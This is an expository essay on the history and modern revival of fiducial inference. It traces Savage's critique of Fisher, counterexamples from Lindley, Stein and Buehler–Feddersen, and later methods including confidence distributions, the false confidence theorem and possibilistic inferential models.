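L. J. Savage thought that no premises could give such a probability unless they included a prior. In *The Foundations of Statistics Reconsidered*, a paper he read at a symposium in Berkeley in 1960 and published in its proceedings the next year, he described fiducial probability as "a bold attempt to make the Bayesian omelet without breaking the Bayesian eggs". The omelet is a posterior distribution, and the eggs are the priors a Bayesian must commit to in order to get one.

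Sono (2003) explains in *統計学の基礎に関するサヴェジ氏の再考について* that the remark comes in a section on objectivity and subjectivity. Frequentists usually called their methods objective. Savage answered that these methods left more to personal choice than his did, because a frequentist with the data in hand can still choose among many acceptable procedures and gets only loose advice about which to use. He discussed two attempts to remove this choice. One was Wald's minimax rule, which picks the procedure whose worst possible result is least bad. About twelve years earlier, Savage had hoped it would be "an almost universal answer", but it had disappointed him. The other was fiducial probability, and the omelet remark is only about that.

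Savage came to believe that conclusions should depend on the data only through the likelihood, and he credited Barnard and Fisher with first proposing this principle.

### Personal probability

Savage thought a probability measures one person's opinion, which we can discover from that person's choices. Suppose he offers to pay you $10 if the horse you pick wins a race. Your choice shows him which horse you think most likely to win, even if you never name a number. In 1954 Savage set out rules of consistency for choices like this. He proved that a *coherent* person, one who follows the rules, acts as though they had given every event a probability. He admitted that people can usually work out their probabilities for important events only very crudely, and that a theory of opinion seems at first to conflict with scientific objectivity.

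In 1955 Savage and Dennis Lindley worked out how a prior can emerge from choices made without stating one. Suppose a seed merchant knows that a batch is either good or bad. Any test of the batch has two error rates, one for rejecting good batches and one for accepting bad ones. If the merchant is equally happy with a test whose rates are 2% and 8% and one whose rates are 6% and 4%, they should be just as happy to choose between the two by tossing a coin, which gives average rates of 4% and 6%. If we plot one error rate against the other, the tests the merchant finds equally good therefore lie on a straight line. A similar argument shows that all such lines are parallel.

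This merchant always accepts one more percentage point of the first error in return for one less of the second. If accepting a bad batch costs three times as much as rejecting a good one, the merchant is acting as though good batches were three times as probable as bad ones. The merchant may never have thought about how common bad batches are, but these choices imply a prior. The merchant also has to keep the same rate for every experiment, large or small. People who always reject good batches 5% of the time, however many seeds they plant, do not usually keep to one rate.

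Fisher would have objected that a scientist is not a merchant. Savage replied that on the personal view a probability doesn't depend on what someone stands to gain, so the same probability can serve for both inference and action. He also noticed that Fisher himself cared about the cost of experiments and had warned that guided missiles would fail if people used his opponents' methods. But Savage's reply only works for someone who accepts the rules of consistency, and Fisher had never agreed that rational belief must obey the laws of probability.

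Savage had earlier been less critical of frequentist methods. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he promised to justify them by personal probability, and he gave fiducial probability less than a page. In a London lecture in 1959, he said his attitude had "changed materially" since then, because he now thought personal probability could change how statisticians worked. The following year he told the Berkeley audience that he had been "too deeply in the grip of frequentist tradition" to do a thorough job. In the preface to a new edition, Savage (1972) wrote that the book had failed to justify one frequentist method after another, and that "Freud alone could explain" how his "rash and unfulfilled promise" had survived so many revisions. His list of ill-founded methods there ends with fiducial probability, "in a sort of class by itself".

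### The prior behind a posterior

Savage's omelet joke has an argument behind it. Fisher wanted to use fiducial probabilities as posterior probabilities. Anyone whose posterior probabilities are consistent with one another across every possible result is acting as though they had a prior. So either the fiducial argument relies on a prior that Fisher didn't mention, or its probabilities are inconsistent.

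Savage's description of Fisher's aim fits the Fisher of the 1950s well, but not his 1930 paper, in which the fiducial 5% was the failure rate of a rule. A rule can have a failure rate without anyone having a prior. In 1956, however, Fisher used a fiducial distribution as the prior in a Bayesian calculation. According to Zabell, he also came close to treating probability as a state of knowledge. In 1959 he wrote that a probability statement doesn't imply that its population exists, only that our uncertainty is "just as if we knew" that the sample was drawn at random from one. The first two editions of his 1956 book refer to the role of "subjective ignorance" in probability statements, and the third edition changes this phrase to "well specified ignorance".

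Fisher also said fairly plainly that he was doing without Bayes's postulate. In 1941 he had conceded that Jeffreys might be right to think Student's method needed a new postulate. But in the 1956 book he wrote that Jeffreys and others had introduced new axioms to fill what they felt was a gap, while his own treatment "involves no new axiom". Those axioms were modern versions of Bayes's postulate.

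We can check whether a fiducial distribution has a hidden prior by running Bayes's theorem backwards, dividing the distribution by the likelihood. If there is a hidden prior, the result should be the same whatever the data.

For the lamp that lasted T years, the fiducial density of the failure rate θ is T exp(−θT) and the likelihood is θ exp(−θT). Dividing the fiducial density by the likelihood gives T/θ, which is proportional to 1/θ for every T. So the fiducial distribution is the posterior that results from a prior proportional to 1/θ. Jeffreys had proposed a prior of the same form for an unknown standard deviation.

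In his 1970 lecture on Fisher, published posthumously, Savage noted that the most important fiducial distributions coincide with posteriors from standard priors. For a normal population, for example, a uniform prior on the mean and on the logarithm of the variance gives Fisher's distributions.

Fisher could reply that he never assumed the prior 1/θ, which appears nowhere in his derivation. He had given much the same answer in 1921, when Pearson's group read a uniform prior into his estimate of a correlation. That answer was good in 1921 because he was claiming only that one value made the data more probable than other values did. But a fiducial distribution gives probabilities for the possible lifetimes themselves. Anyone who accepts all of these probabilities, and uses them as Fisher did in 1956, draws exactly the same conclusions as someone who believed in the prior 1/θ. Fisher allowed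 fiducial distributions only for people who know nothing about θ beforehand, so 1/θ is in effect the kind of prior from ignorance that he had rejected in 1922.

But the fiducial argument doesn't follow a hidden prior consistently. Suppose we watch a radioactive source until it has emitted three particles, which takes 30 seconds. The likelihood is proportional to θ³ exp(−30θ), and the fiducial argument gives the same distribution as the prior 1/θ. If we had instead decided to watch for 30 seconds and counted three particles, the likelihood would be the same, so a Bayesian with that prior would draw the same conclusion. But the second experiment has no exact fiducial distribution for Fisher, because its result is a count. Savage took this example from the statistician Francis Anscombe and thought it more disturbing than Fisher's other departures from likelihood.

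### Lindley's theorem

The lamp is a favorable case because a prior can produce its fiducial distribution. *Fiducial distributions and prior distributions* (Grundy, 1956) gives an example of a fiducial distribution that no prior can produce. *Fiducial Distributions and Bayes' Theorem* (Lindley, 1958) gives the exact conditions under which a prior can produce the fiducial distribution in problems with one parameter.

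His answer depends on the idea of a *location parameter*, which shifts the whole distribution without altering its shape. The mean of a normal curve with a known spread is one example. A lamp's failure rate is not a location parameter, because doubling it halves every lifetime instead of moving them all by the same amount. But halving a number always reduces its logarithm by the same amount, so taking logarithms of both the lifetime and the rate turns the lamp into a location problem. Lindley proved that a fiducial distribution is a posterior only if some change of scale, for the data and the parameter, produces a location problem. The prior must then be uniform on the parameter's new scale. For the lamp, this means a uniform prior for log θ, or 1/θ on the original scale. *Fiducial and Posterior Sampling*, a later study, adds that the proof needs some smoothness conditions and calls it the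 best result for a single parameter.

Lindley's example of a problem that fails the condition looks quite similar to the lamp. A positive quantity x has the density

θ²(x + 1) exp(−xθ)/(θ + 1)

We would get this density if a share θ/(θ + 1) of devices had one lamp and the rest had two, with the second lamp taking over when the first failed. The probability of a result greater than x is

exp(−xθ)[1 + xθ/(1 + θ)]

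This falls from 1 to 0 as θ increases, so Fisher's argument works as before. It takes this expression as the fiducial probability that the true rate is more than θ. Differentiating it and reversing the sign gives the fiducial density

xθ exp(−xθ)[θ + 2 + x(1 + θ)]/(1 + θ)²

When we divide the fiducial density by the likelihood, the result is proportional to [θ + 2 + x(1 + θ)]/[θ(1 + θ)], which still depends on x. Each observation would need a different prior, so no single prior gives the fiducial distribution as its posterior.

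This causes trouble as soon as we have a second observation, y. We can take the fiducial distribution from x as our prior and multiply it by the likelihood of y, which is how Fisher combined his two kinds of radioactive data. The result is proportional to

θ³ exp(−(x + y)θ)[θ + 2 + x(1 + θ)]/(1 + θ)³

If we start from y and then bring in x, only the factor in square brackets changes, becoming θ + 2 + y(1 + θ). The answer therefore depends on which observation we use first. That can't happen when we apply Bayes's theorem to independent observations, because we are only multiplying their likelihoods together.

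Suppose the two results are 0.2 and 1.8. The probability that θ is more than 1 is 64.3% if we start from 0.2 and 65.8% if we start from 1.8. Applying the fiducial argument directly to the total, 2.0, which is a sufficient statistic, gives 65.4%. These differences are too small to change anyone's decision, but if the figures were ordinary probabilities based on the same information, they would be identical.

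Fisher's insistence on sufficient statistics gave him a reason to prefer 65.4%. But if he must use the total, he can't use the fiducial distribution from one observation as a prior for the next, and his 1956 example did something very similar. He answered Lindley's review by saying that he had been following Bayes's own method. That answer works for the radioactive source, because waiting times, like the lifetimes of lamps, reduce to a location problem, but it doesn't help with Lindley's density. The absence of a prior alone would not have bothered Fisher, who had said since 1930 that fiducial distributions need not agree with posteriors. The dependence on order was harder for him to dismiss, because by then he held that fiducial probabilities were probabilities in the ordinary sense.

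A frequentist can also read Lindley's theorem as a problem for Bayesians. If a posterior's upper limits were right exactly as often as stated, for every θ and every percentage, that posterior would have to be the fiducial distribution. In Lindley's example no prior gives that distribution, so no prior can give limits that are always right as often as stated. Fraser, a Canadian statistician sympathetic to Fisher's aims, compared how often Bayesian and confidence statements are true in problems that are not location problems. Savage would have been unmoved, because he did not judge opinions by their success rate at each fixed value of θ. The theorem alone doesn't show whether to give up the success rate or the consistency.

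### A hundred clocks

In 1959 the American statistician Charles Stein showed that the fiducial argument can also fail badly in a location problem with many parameters. His example was a set of normal populations, each with its own unknown mean.

Suppose a workshop has a hundred clocks, each exactly one second fast. We measure each clock's error once, with an instrument whose own error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one second. We want to estimate the sum of the squares of the clocks' true errors, which is 100.

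The instrument's errors add to the spread of the measurements. The square of each measurement averages 1 + 1 = 2, so the squares of all the measurements add up to about 200. The fiducial distribution for each clock's true error is a normal curve centered on the measurement, again with a standard deviation of one second. This adds another 1 to the average square for each clock, so the fiducial distribution of the sum is centered near 300. With n clocks, the center is too high by about 2n, because the calculation adds the effect of the instrument's errors a second time when it should subtract it.

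The standard deviation of this fiducial distribution is only about 32, so it gives almost no probability to the true value of 100. In practically every set of measurements, the value that the sum supposedly has a 95% probability of exceeding will be well above 100, so the problem isn't due to an unlucky sample. The same fault occurs with μ² for a single mean, but it is much larger here.

Applying Fisher's 1930 argument to the sum of the squared measurements gives a much better answer. The sampling distribution of that sum depends only on the sum we want to know, and an observed total of 200 gives a fiducial distribution with 90% of its probability between about 65 and 145. So the fiducial argument gives two incompatible distributions for one quantity. Fisher usually chose between such distributions by using all the information in the sample. Here that rule seems to favor the wrong distribution,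 because that one uses the hundred separate measurements and the better one uses only the sum of their squares.

A Bayesian who adopts a uniform prior for each clock's error gets the same posterior, centered near 300, so it would be unfair to blame the result on the lack of a prior. For a hundred clocks, the uniform prior expresses a very strong opinion about the sum of the squared errors, though it may seem harmless for one. If we assume each error is equally likely to be anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000 seconds, for example, we are practically certain in advance that the sum is in the tens of millions. Fisher's old objection about scales applies here, since a prior meant to express ignorance of the separate errors implies definite knowledge of the sum of their squares.

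A Bayesian can do better with a prior that uses information about clocks. If the clocks' errors follow a normal curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of one second, a total of 200 gives a posterior mean of 100 for the sum of squares. Fisher would have accepted this prior if the workshop's records supported it. So Stein's example supports Savage's view that we need a prior, but the prior has to represent real opinions or knowledge.

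### Recognizable subsets

By 1956 Fisher had an answer to the charge that he was getting a posterior without a prior. A gambler who can't recognize any relevant subset of throws doesn't need a prior to give the next throw a 1/6 chance of being an ace. Fisher thought that, for the same reason, someone with no prior knowledge could apply a fiducial rule's 95% success rate to a single sample.

Savage quoted Fisher's explanation at length as an example of the attempt, "its futility, and Fisher's dogged blindness about it all". He also thought nobody knew exactly what "fiducial probability" meant, because Fisher had rejected his own clearest definition and replaced it only with examples. But Savage didn't show where the explanation went wrong. If Fisher was right that no such subset exists, he had a reason other than a prior for moving from the general rate to the particular case.

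Fisher's evidence for this was weak. He used Student's t as his example and argued that the sample's average and standard deviation contain all the information about the population. If we also know nothing beforehand, he wrote, "there is no possibility" of recognizing a subset with a different rate. Barnard read a draft in October 1955 and questioned this part. Fisher replied that the point could "scarcely be disputed", but three days later Barnard was still asking about it. Zabell concludes that Fisher was relying on intuition and had no proof. In private Fisher was less confident. He once told Savage, "I don't understand yet what fiducial probability does," and thought people would have to live with it for a long time before they found out.

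In 1963, the year after Fisher died, Robert Buehler and A. P. Feddersen showed that his claim is false for the example he had chosen. They considered two measurements from a normal population whose mean, μ, and standard deviation are both unknown. Since μ is also the median, it lies between the two measurements half the time. Student's t gives the same 50%, and Fisher would have applied that probability to the two measurements actually observed.

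Buehler and Feddersen picked out the pairs of measurements whose average, ignoring its sign, is at most three quarters of the distance between them. This happens when one measurement is positive and the other negative, or when one is at least five times the other. Anyone can check this from the data alone. Among such pairs, μ lies between the two measurements at least 51.8% of the time, whatever the mean and standard deviation of the population.

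The difference between 50% and 51.8% is small, but Brown (1967), in *The Conditional Level of Student's t Test*, found a larger one. Brown also included pairs of the same sign in which one measurement is at least about 2.4 times the other. Among all the pairs included, μ lies between the two measurements at least two thirds of the time.

The two thirds is easy to check when μ is zero. Half of all pairs then have opposite signs, so they qualify and have μ between them. Another quarter have the same sign but are far enough apart to qualify, and the remaining quarter don't qualify. So μ lies between the measurements in two of every three qualifying pairs. If μ is far from zero, a pair usually qualifies only when the measurements are unusually far apart, and such pairs are likely to have μ between them. We could also replace zero with any other number, as long as we choose it before taking the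 measurements and subtract it from both.

Suppose someone believes Fisher's 50% and will always accept an even bet on whether μ lies between the measurements. An opponent who bets that it does, but only when the pair qualifies under Brown's rule, will win at least two thirds of the bets in the long run. The opponent can do this without knowing anything about the population, though Fisher had supposed that it required prior knowledge.

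In 1933 Fisher made a similar point against Jeffreys about the gap between measurements, but he judged the gap against a standard deviation that neither man was supposed to know. He may have thought that no one could recognize widely separated pairs without knowing it. Buehler and Feddersen found a way to recognize some of them when the standard deviation is unknown.

Jeffreys's solution has the same weakness. A uniform prior for μ and for log σ, where σ is the standard deviation, also gives a 50% probability that μ lies between the measurements, so the same opponent would win against someone who used it. The opponent can win because the prior has an infinite total and is not a genuine probability distribution. With a genuine prior, the posterior probabilities are right on average over the populations the prior describes, even if we look only at pairs of a certain kind, so an opponent who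 knows only the data can't have the advantage in every population. Savage's demand for a coherent prior is therefore stricter than a demand for some formula that serves as one.

Brown extended the result to samples of every size and to every level of Student's two-sided test. For two measurements and a 95% interval, there is a recognizable class of samples in which the interval contains μ at least 97.4% of the time. But Brown doubted this would lead to a useful new method, and he wasn't sure any reasonable test could avoid the problem.

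These errors are all on the side of caution. Robinson, in *Properties of Student's t* (1976), proved that an opponent can't profit in every population by betting that the stated percentages are too high, so there is no recognizable class in which Student's intervals are less reliable than stated whatever the population. Robinson also reported that Fisher's intervals for the Behrens–Fisher problem contain the true difference more often than stated. A scientist who relies on either method will therefore not be systematically overconfident. But Fisher had claimed that no recognizable subset had a higher or lower rate, and he needed this to turn a success rate into the probability of a single case.

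## Later attempts to do without a prior

After these counterexamples, few statisticians tried to rescue the fiducial argument, and for the rest of the century it was mostly a historical curiosity. Interest returned in the mid-2000s, and since 2014 supporters of the argument have met Bayesians and frequentists at a series of conferences. The newer methods reuse much of Fisher's reasoning, but nobody has found a way to do without a prior and still get a single distribution that obeys the rules of probability and is reliable for every claim.

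### Dempster's ranges

Fisher's 1930 argument did not work for counts. In the 1960s the American statistician Arthur Dempster found a version that does, but it gives a range instead of a single probability. *Possibilistic Radial Transport for Approximate IM Inference* (2026) describes his central idea as giving probability to sets of parameter values rather than to single values. Glenn Shafer developed this into a general theory of evidence in 1976.

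Suppose each of the gardener's three seeds has a hidden number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and germinates if its number is below p. Each seed then germinates with probability p. If two germinate, p must lie between the second-smallest number and the largest. We never see the numbers, but, like Fisher, we still treat them as random after seeing the result.

The whole gap lies above 1/2 if at least two of the three numbers do, which has probability 1/2. At least part of the gap lies above 1/2 if at least one of the numbers does, which has probability 7/8. So the probability that more than half the batch would germinate is between 50% and 87.5%. The lower figure is called the *belief* in the claim, and the upper one its *plausibility*. Before the gardener plants anything, the range is 0 to 100%, which seems a better description of ignorance than the 50% a uniform prior gives.

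Dawid doubts that we can simply assume the hidden numbers keep their distribution, because we also learn which seeds had the smaller numbers. He compares this to hearing from a man with two children that one of them is a boy. If the man was answering "Do you have a boy?", the probability that he has two is 1/3. If the question was "How many boys do you have?", the probability is zero. To update correctly, we have to know what else we might have learned, and Dawid thinks the model of the seeds doesn't specify this.

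### Generalized fiducial inference

Jan Hannig, a statistician at the University of North Carolina, wanted a single distribution for the parameter. His *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) starts with an equation that expresses the data in terms of the parameter and a random quantity. For the lamp, the equation is T = U/θ, where U is the pivot θT. Solving it for θ while keeping U's distribution gives Fisher's fiducial distribution again.

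When there are more observations than parameters, the equation has no solution for most values of U. Hannig keeps only the values of U for which some parameter value comes very close to reproducing the data. For continuous data, the resulting density is usually the likelihood multiplied by a weight that measures how quickly the data in the equation would change with the parameter. For the lamp, the weight is T/θ, so the result is the same as with a prior proportional to 1/θ. In other problems, the weight depends on the data and the parameter in a way that no prior can match.

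For counts, Hannig recommends averaging the two ends of a range like Dempster's. The gardener then gets 11/16, or 69%, for "more than half". A uniform prior also gives 11/16, but the two distributions differ. The probability that less than a quarter would germinate is 8.6% with Hannig's method and 5.1% with the uniform prior.

Savage would have disliked the way this method treats stopping rules. Suppose a gardener plants seeds until one germinates, and the third one does. The averaged probability that p is below 1/2 is 81%. If the gardener had planned to plant three seeds and one had germinated, it would be 69%, although the likelihoods in the two cases are proportional. Hannig presents this as a natural feature of the method, which also takes account of nearby data that we might have observed.

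A more awkward problem is that different equations can describe the same data and lead to different distributions. Dawid sees no principled way to make the extra choices that Hannig's method needs. The main argument for the method is practical. Hannig and his colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, its intervals cover the true value at close to the stated rate in large samples.

### Priors chosen by rule

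Many Bayesians accept a similar justification. They keep the prior but choose it by a rule, as Jeffreys did, so that it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Jeffreys's prior gives the gardener a 71% probability for "more than half". Martin (2023) points out in *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* that a default prior that suits the parameters as a whole can't suit every quantity we might calculate from them. Stein's hundred clocks are an example.

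José Bernardo and James Berger developed *reference priors* to deal with this. A reference prior can depend on the quantity being estimated, so we could use one prior for a single clock and another for the sum of squares. This can give good answers to both questions, but it means holding two incompatible sets of beliefs about the same clocks, which Savage's rules of consistency forbid.

### Confidence distributions

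Other statisticians kept Neyman's guarantee but gave up the claim that the results were ordinary probabilities. A *confidence distribution* collects the confidence limits for every percentage into one curve. Hjort and Schweder (2026), in *Confidence Distributions and Related Themes*, write that frequentists can use it as Bayesians use a posterior. For the lamp it is identical to Fisher's distribution, but its users claim only that the limits are right as often as stated.

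The difference matters when we calculate one quantity from several others. Suppose tracking data indicate that two satellites will pass 5 units apart, with an error whose standard deviation is 2.5 units in each of two directions. They will collide if the true distance is less than 2 units. A Bayesian with uniform priors or a follower of Fisher would give each coordinate a normal distribution centered on its measured value, then work out the distribution of the distance. This gives a 5% probability of a collision, but it counts the effect of the measurement errors twice, as in the clock example.

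We get a confidence distribution for the distance from how the measured distance varies. If the true distance were 2, the measured distance would exceed 5 in 22% of cases, so the confidence in a collision is 22%. Even if the satellites were heading for each other's exact centers, the measured distance would exceed 5 in 13.5% of cases, so a distance of exactly zero gets 13.5% of the confidence.

This example comes from *Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020). The true distance is 1.99, so the satellites will just collide. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0 to 8.63, while the Bayesian interval runs from 2.01 to 9.57 and excludes the true distance. One sample proves little, but the paper also reports simulations of 100,000 samples at each of several levels of error. The confidence method gave "no collision" more than 95% confidence in only about 5% of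 them. The Bayesian method gave "no collision" a higher probability as the error increased.

However, we can't treat these figures as parts of one joint distribution, so each new quantity needs its own calculation from the sampling distribution. Schweder and Hjort themselves advised against joint confidence distributions because "they might easily lead the statistician astray" (quoted in *An imprecise-probabilistic characterization of frequentist statistical inference*, 2021).

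### The false confidence theorem

Cunen and colleagues were replying to Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017). *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* had identified the same problem in the way operators calculate collision risks. Suppose the uncertainty in the distance is ten times the combined size of the two satellites. Even if the best estimate is a head-on collision, the calculated probability of a collision is only 1 − exp(−1/200), or 0.5%. The operator will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites won't collide. Uncertainties of this size are common, because satellites are meters across and tracking errors are usually hundreds of meters.

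This would make sense if the satellites' paths were themselves random. If an operator fires a badly controlled thruster on a satellite that would otherwise be certain to collide, a more erratic push gives it a better chance of missing. But recalculating its path from worse data doesn't move the satellite.

NASA analysts treat any collision probability above 0.044% as high risk, rather than taking the probabilities literally. Balch and colleagues calculated that this threshold catches 91% of head-on collisions when the uncertainty is ten times the combined size, 65% when it is twenty times, and none when it is more than about 34 times.

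They then proved that the problem is general. Their theorem applies to any method that turns each set of data into a probability distribution for the parameter, with a density that never becomes infinite. For any true value, any high level of belief, such as 99%, and any high frequency, such as 999 samples in 1,000, there is a false claim to which the method assigns at least that much belief at least that often.

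Suppose we measure a quantity whose true value is 10, with a normal error whose standard deviation is 1. The fiducial density is never higher than 0.4, so the interval from 9.95 to 10.05 never has a probability above 4%. The claim that the true value lies outside this interval is false, but it has a probability of at least 96% in every sample. The same argument proves the result for other densities and levels of belief, if we choose a narrow enough interval around the true value.

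A scientist might reply that nobody would make such a claim, and that we can construct it only because we already know the true value. Balch and colleagues concede that users have to judge case by case whether the affected claims matter. In a 2025 review, Martin gives a more ordinary example. A line with intercept 0.3 and slope 0.1 crosses zero at −3. In simulated sets of 25 points scattered around this line, a standard default posterior often gave high probability to the false claim that the crossing was to the right of −1. It is hard to tell from these data whether the line slopes up or down. Martin suspects that the problem mostly affects ratios, distances and other nonlinear combinations of the parameters, but no one has worked out exactly which claims are affected.

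*Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) argues that the theorem does not apply to the satellites' confidence distribution, because the point mass at zero violates the theorem's assumption about the density. That is correct, but a false claim can still get nearly all the confidence. If the true distance is 1.99, one such claim is that the distance is not very close to 1.99. Cunen and colleagues were more careful and promised protection only for claims about intervals.

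### Possibilities instead of probabilities

Martin blames the additivity of probability. Any belief we withhold from "collision" goes to "no collision", even when the data are too poor to support either. He concludes that, without a prior, no method based on ordinary probability can be reliable for every claim. With Chuanhai Liu, he had been developing *inferential models*, which, like Dempster's method, give each claim a lower and an upper figure.

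In the recent version, we take each possible parameter value and ask how often it would produce data that fit it no better than ours do. We measure fit by relative likelihood, which is one for the best-fitting value:

π(θ) = probability, if θ is true, that the relative likelihood of θ is no higher than the one observed

This is the *possibility* of θ. The possibility of a range of values is the highest possibility of any value in it, whereas an ordinary probability would be the sum over those values. The lower figure for a claim is one minus the possibility that the claim is false.

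Suppose nine of the gardener's twelve seeds germinate. If p is 1/2, the results that fit no better than nine does are three or fewer and nine or more. Their total probability, 0.146, is the possibility of p = 1/2. No smaller p has a higher possibility, so "half or less" also has a possibility of 0.146. The lower figure for "more than half" is therefore 85%, and the upper one is 100%.

| Probability that more than half would germinate | 2 of 3 seeds germinate | 9 of 12 seeds germinate |
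|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 69% | 95% |
| Jeffreys's prior | 71% | 96% |
| Hannig's average | 69% | 95% |
| Dempster's range | 50% to 88% | 93% to 98% |
| Martin's range | 0% to 100% | 85% to 100% |

With three seeds, Martin's method gives the gardener no information about this claim. This caution allows the method to guarantee that, whatever the true value, the lower figure for any false claim exceeds 95% in at most 5% of samples, even if someone chooses the claim after seeing the data. In the measurement example, the lower figure for "not between 9.95 and 10.05" exceeds 95% in only about 4% of samples, whereas the fiducial probability exceeds 95% in every sample.

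In *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian—frequentist via media*, Martin (2023) compares two claims about a quantity measured as 7, again with a standard deviation of 1. The first claim is that the quantity lies between 7.7 and 8, and the second is that it lies between 7.7 and 20. The second is about three times as probable in the ordinary sense, but both have a possibility of 48%, because 7.7 is the value in each range that fits the data best. Martin thinks this is right, since adding values that fit badly doesn't make a claim more compatible with the data. That is a reasonable way to measure compatibility, but anyone offered a free bet on one of the two ranges should still choose the wider one.

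Martin's work also explains why Fisher's argument succeeded as far as it did. In problems with enough symmetry, such as estimating the mean of a normal curve, the fiducial distribution is the single probability distribution that best approximates the possibilities. It assigns exactly 95% probability to the 95% confidence interval, and does the same at every other confidence level. This guarantee can fail when we use the fiducial distribution to calculate the distribution of some other quantity.

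In his 2025 review, Martin goes further and calls this kind of approximation the "Fisher–Savage no-Bayesian-eggs omelet". That is hard to reconcile with his 2023 paper on fiducial inference, where he wrote that no fiducial-like argument based on precise probabilities could solve the problem. The approximation is an ordinary probability distribution, so when its density is bounded, the false confidence theorem applies to it too. The approximation provides intervals with the right success rate, which is much less than Fisher wanted.

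Counts still cause problems. In *Probabilistic approximations of possibility measures and fiducial inference for discrete models*, Martin and Patel (2026) show that the possibilities jump at certain parameter values, and that the approximation then puts lumps of probability on single values. For two successes in three seeds, their formula gives a probability of about 19% that p is exactly 1/2. The method keeps its exact guarantee, but a gardener has no particular reason to believe that p is exactly 1/2. Martin and Patel note that the positions of these lumps depend on the data, which can't happen with a Bayesian or fiducial distribution, and suggest that this is why there is still no agreed fiducial solution for counts.

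The guarantee also doesn't determine which inferential model to use. In *Efficient inferential models and their fiducial connections*, Raner (2026) compared several models for estimating the mean of an exponential distribution from five lifetimes, all with exact coverage. Averaged over all confidence levels, the intervals from the model based on relative likelihood were about 9% longer than the best available, and those from another standard choice were about 60% longer. For other problems, one of Raner's methods requires the user to weight parameter values by how much they matter. Raner stresses that these weights need not be beliefs and that the guarantee holds whatever they are, but the user still has to choose a distribution over the parameter before seeing the data.

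### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian who follows Savage can accept the false confidence theorem but deny that it matters, because the theorem is about how often beliefs succeed when the true value is held fixed, and Savage did not judge beliefs by that standard.

Suppose records show that the true distances in close encounters are spread evenly over an area much larger than the tracking errors. If the uncertainty is ten times the satellites' combined size, at most about 0.5% of the encounters with any given reading will end in a collision. "At least 99.5% safe" is therefore accurate for these encounters as a group, though it is always badly wrong for the few pairs that are going to collide, which are the pairs the theorem is about. With such poor data, an operator who insists on catching nearly all of those pairs will have to move satellites in many encounters that were never dangerous. Whether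 that is worth the fuel depends on how bad a collision would be, which a Bayesian would weigh explicitly.

This defense works only if the prior is well founded. Balch and colleagues allow in a footnote that their objection may not apply to a posterior based on real frequencies. But the operators' calculation can be read as using a uniform prior that nobody had checked against records, and the theorem is a fair warning against using such a prior.

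Savage's other argument was that people whose beliefs break the rules of probability can be led into bets they are sure to lose. Martin answers that the argument assumes they will buy or sell a bet at the same price. Someone who buys only at the lower figure and sells only at the upper one also avoids a sure loss. So avoiding such losses doesn't require a single probability, though a person who must act still has to choose somehow when the range is wide.

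*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) revives a complaint Popper made against Bayesians. Suppose one theory is that all swans are white, and another is that they are white in Raleigh and black everywhere else. However many white swans we see in Raleigh, Bayes's theorem leaves the ratio of the two theories' probabilities unchanged from the prior. Popper called this "shattering". But the two theories predict the same observations in Raleigh, so no method should let those observations decide between them. The complaint is valid only against someone whose prior favored one theory without a good reason.

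Martin also argues that statisticians' priorities have changed since Savage's time, because scientists now want methods that have proved reliable in general use. He found that 37 of the 45 papers in the 2022 volume of the journal *Bayesian Analysis* paid significant attention to how their methods perform in repeated samples. This shows that most working Bayesians care about frequencies, but Savage could still be right about what a single person should believe.

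### Verdicts on the revival

Dawid wrote in his 2020 review that all attempts at a fully coherent fiducial theory had "fallen foul of inconsistency and counter-examples", including one that he and Mervyn Stone made in 1982 to see how far the idea would go. He accepts that fiducial methods may still produce good confidence regions, but thinks statisticians have to check this for each problem, except in the simplest cases.

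Hannig wrote in 2014 of a "true resurrection of interest" and judged the methods mainly by how well they work. Bowater (2025), in *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference*, objects that many poor methods could pass a test of average performance. Bowater defends Fisher's step from the general rate to the single case as a judgment we can make if we knew almost nothing about the parameter beforehand. This is close to Fisher's position in 1956, and the recognizable subsets in Student's t are a problem for both.

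In 1992, well before the revival, Zabell called the fiducial argument Fisher's "one great failure". But he thought Fisher was right to look for something between Neyman's rules of behavior and Savage's personal opinions. Fisher's lack of success, he wrote, "means only that the problem remains unsolved, not that it does not exist".
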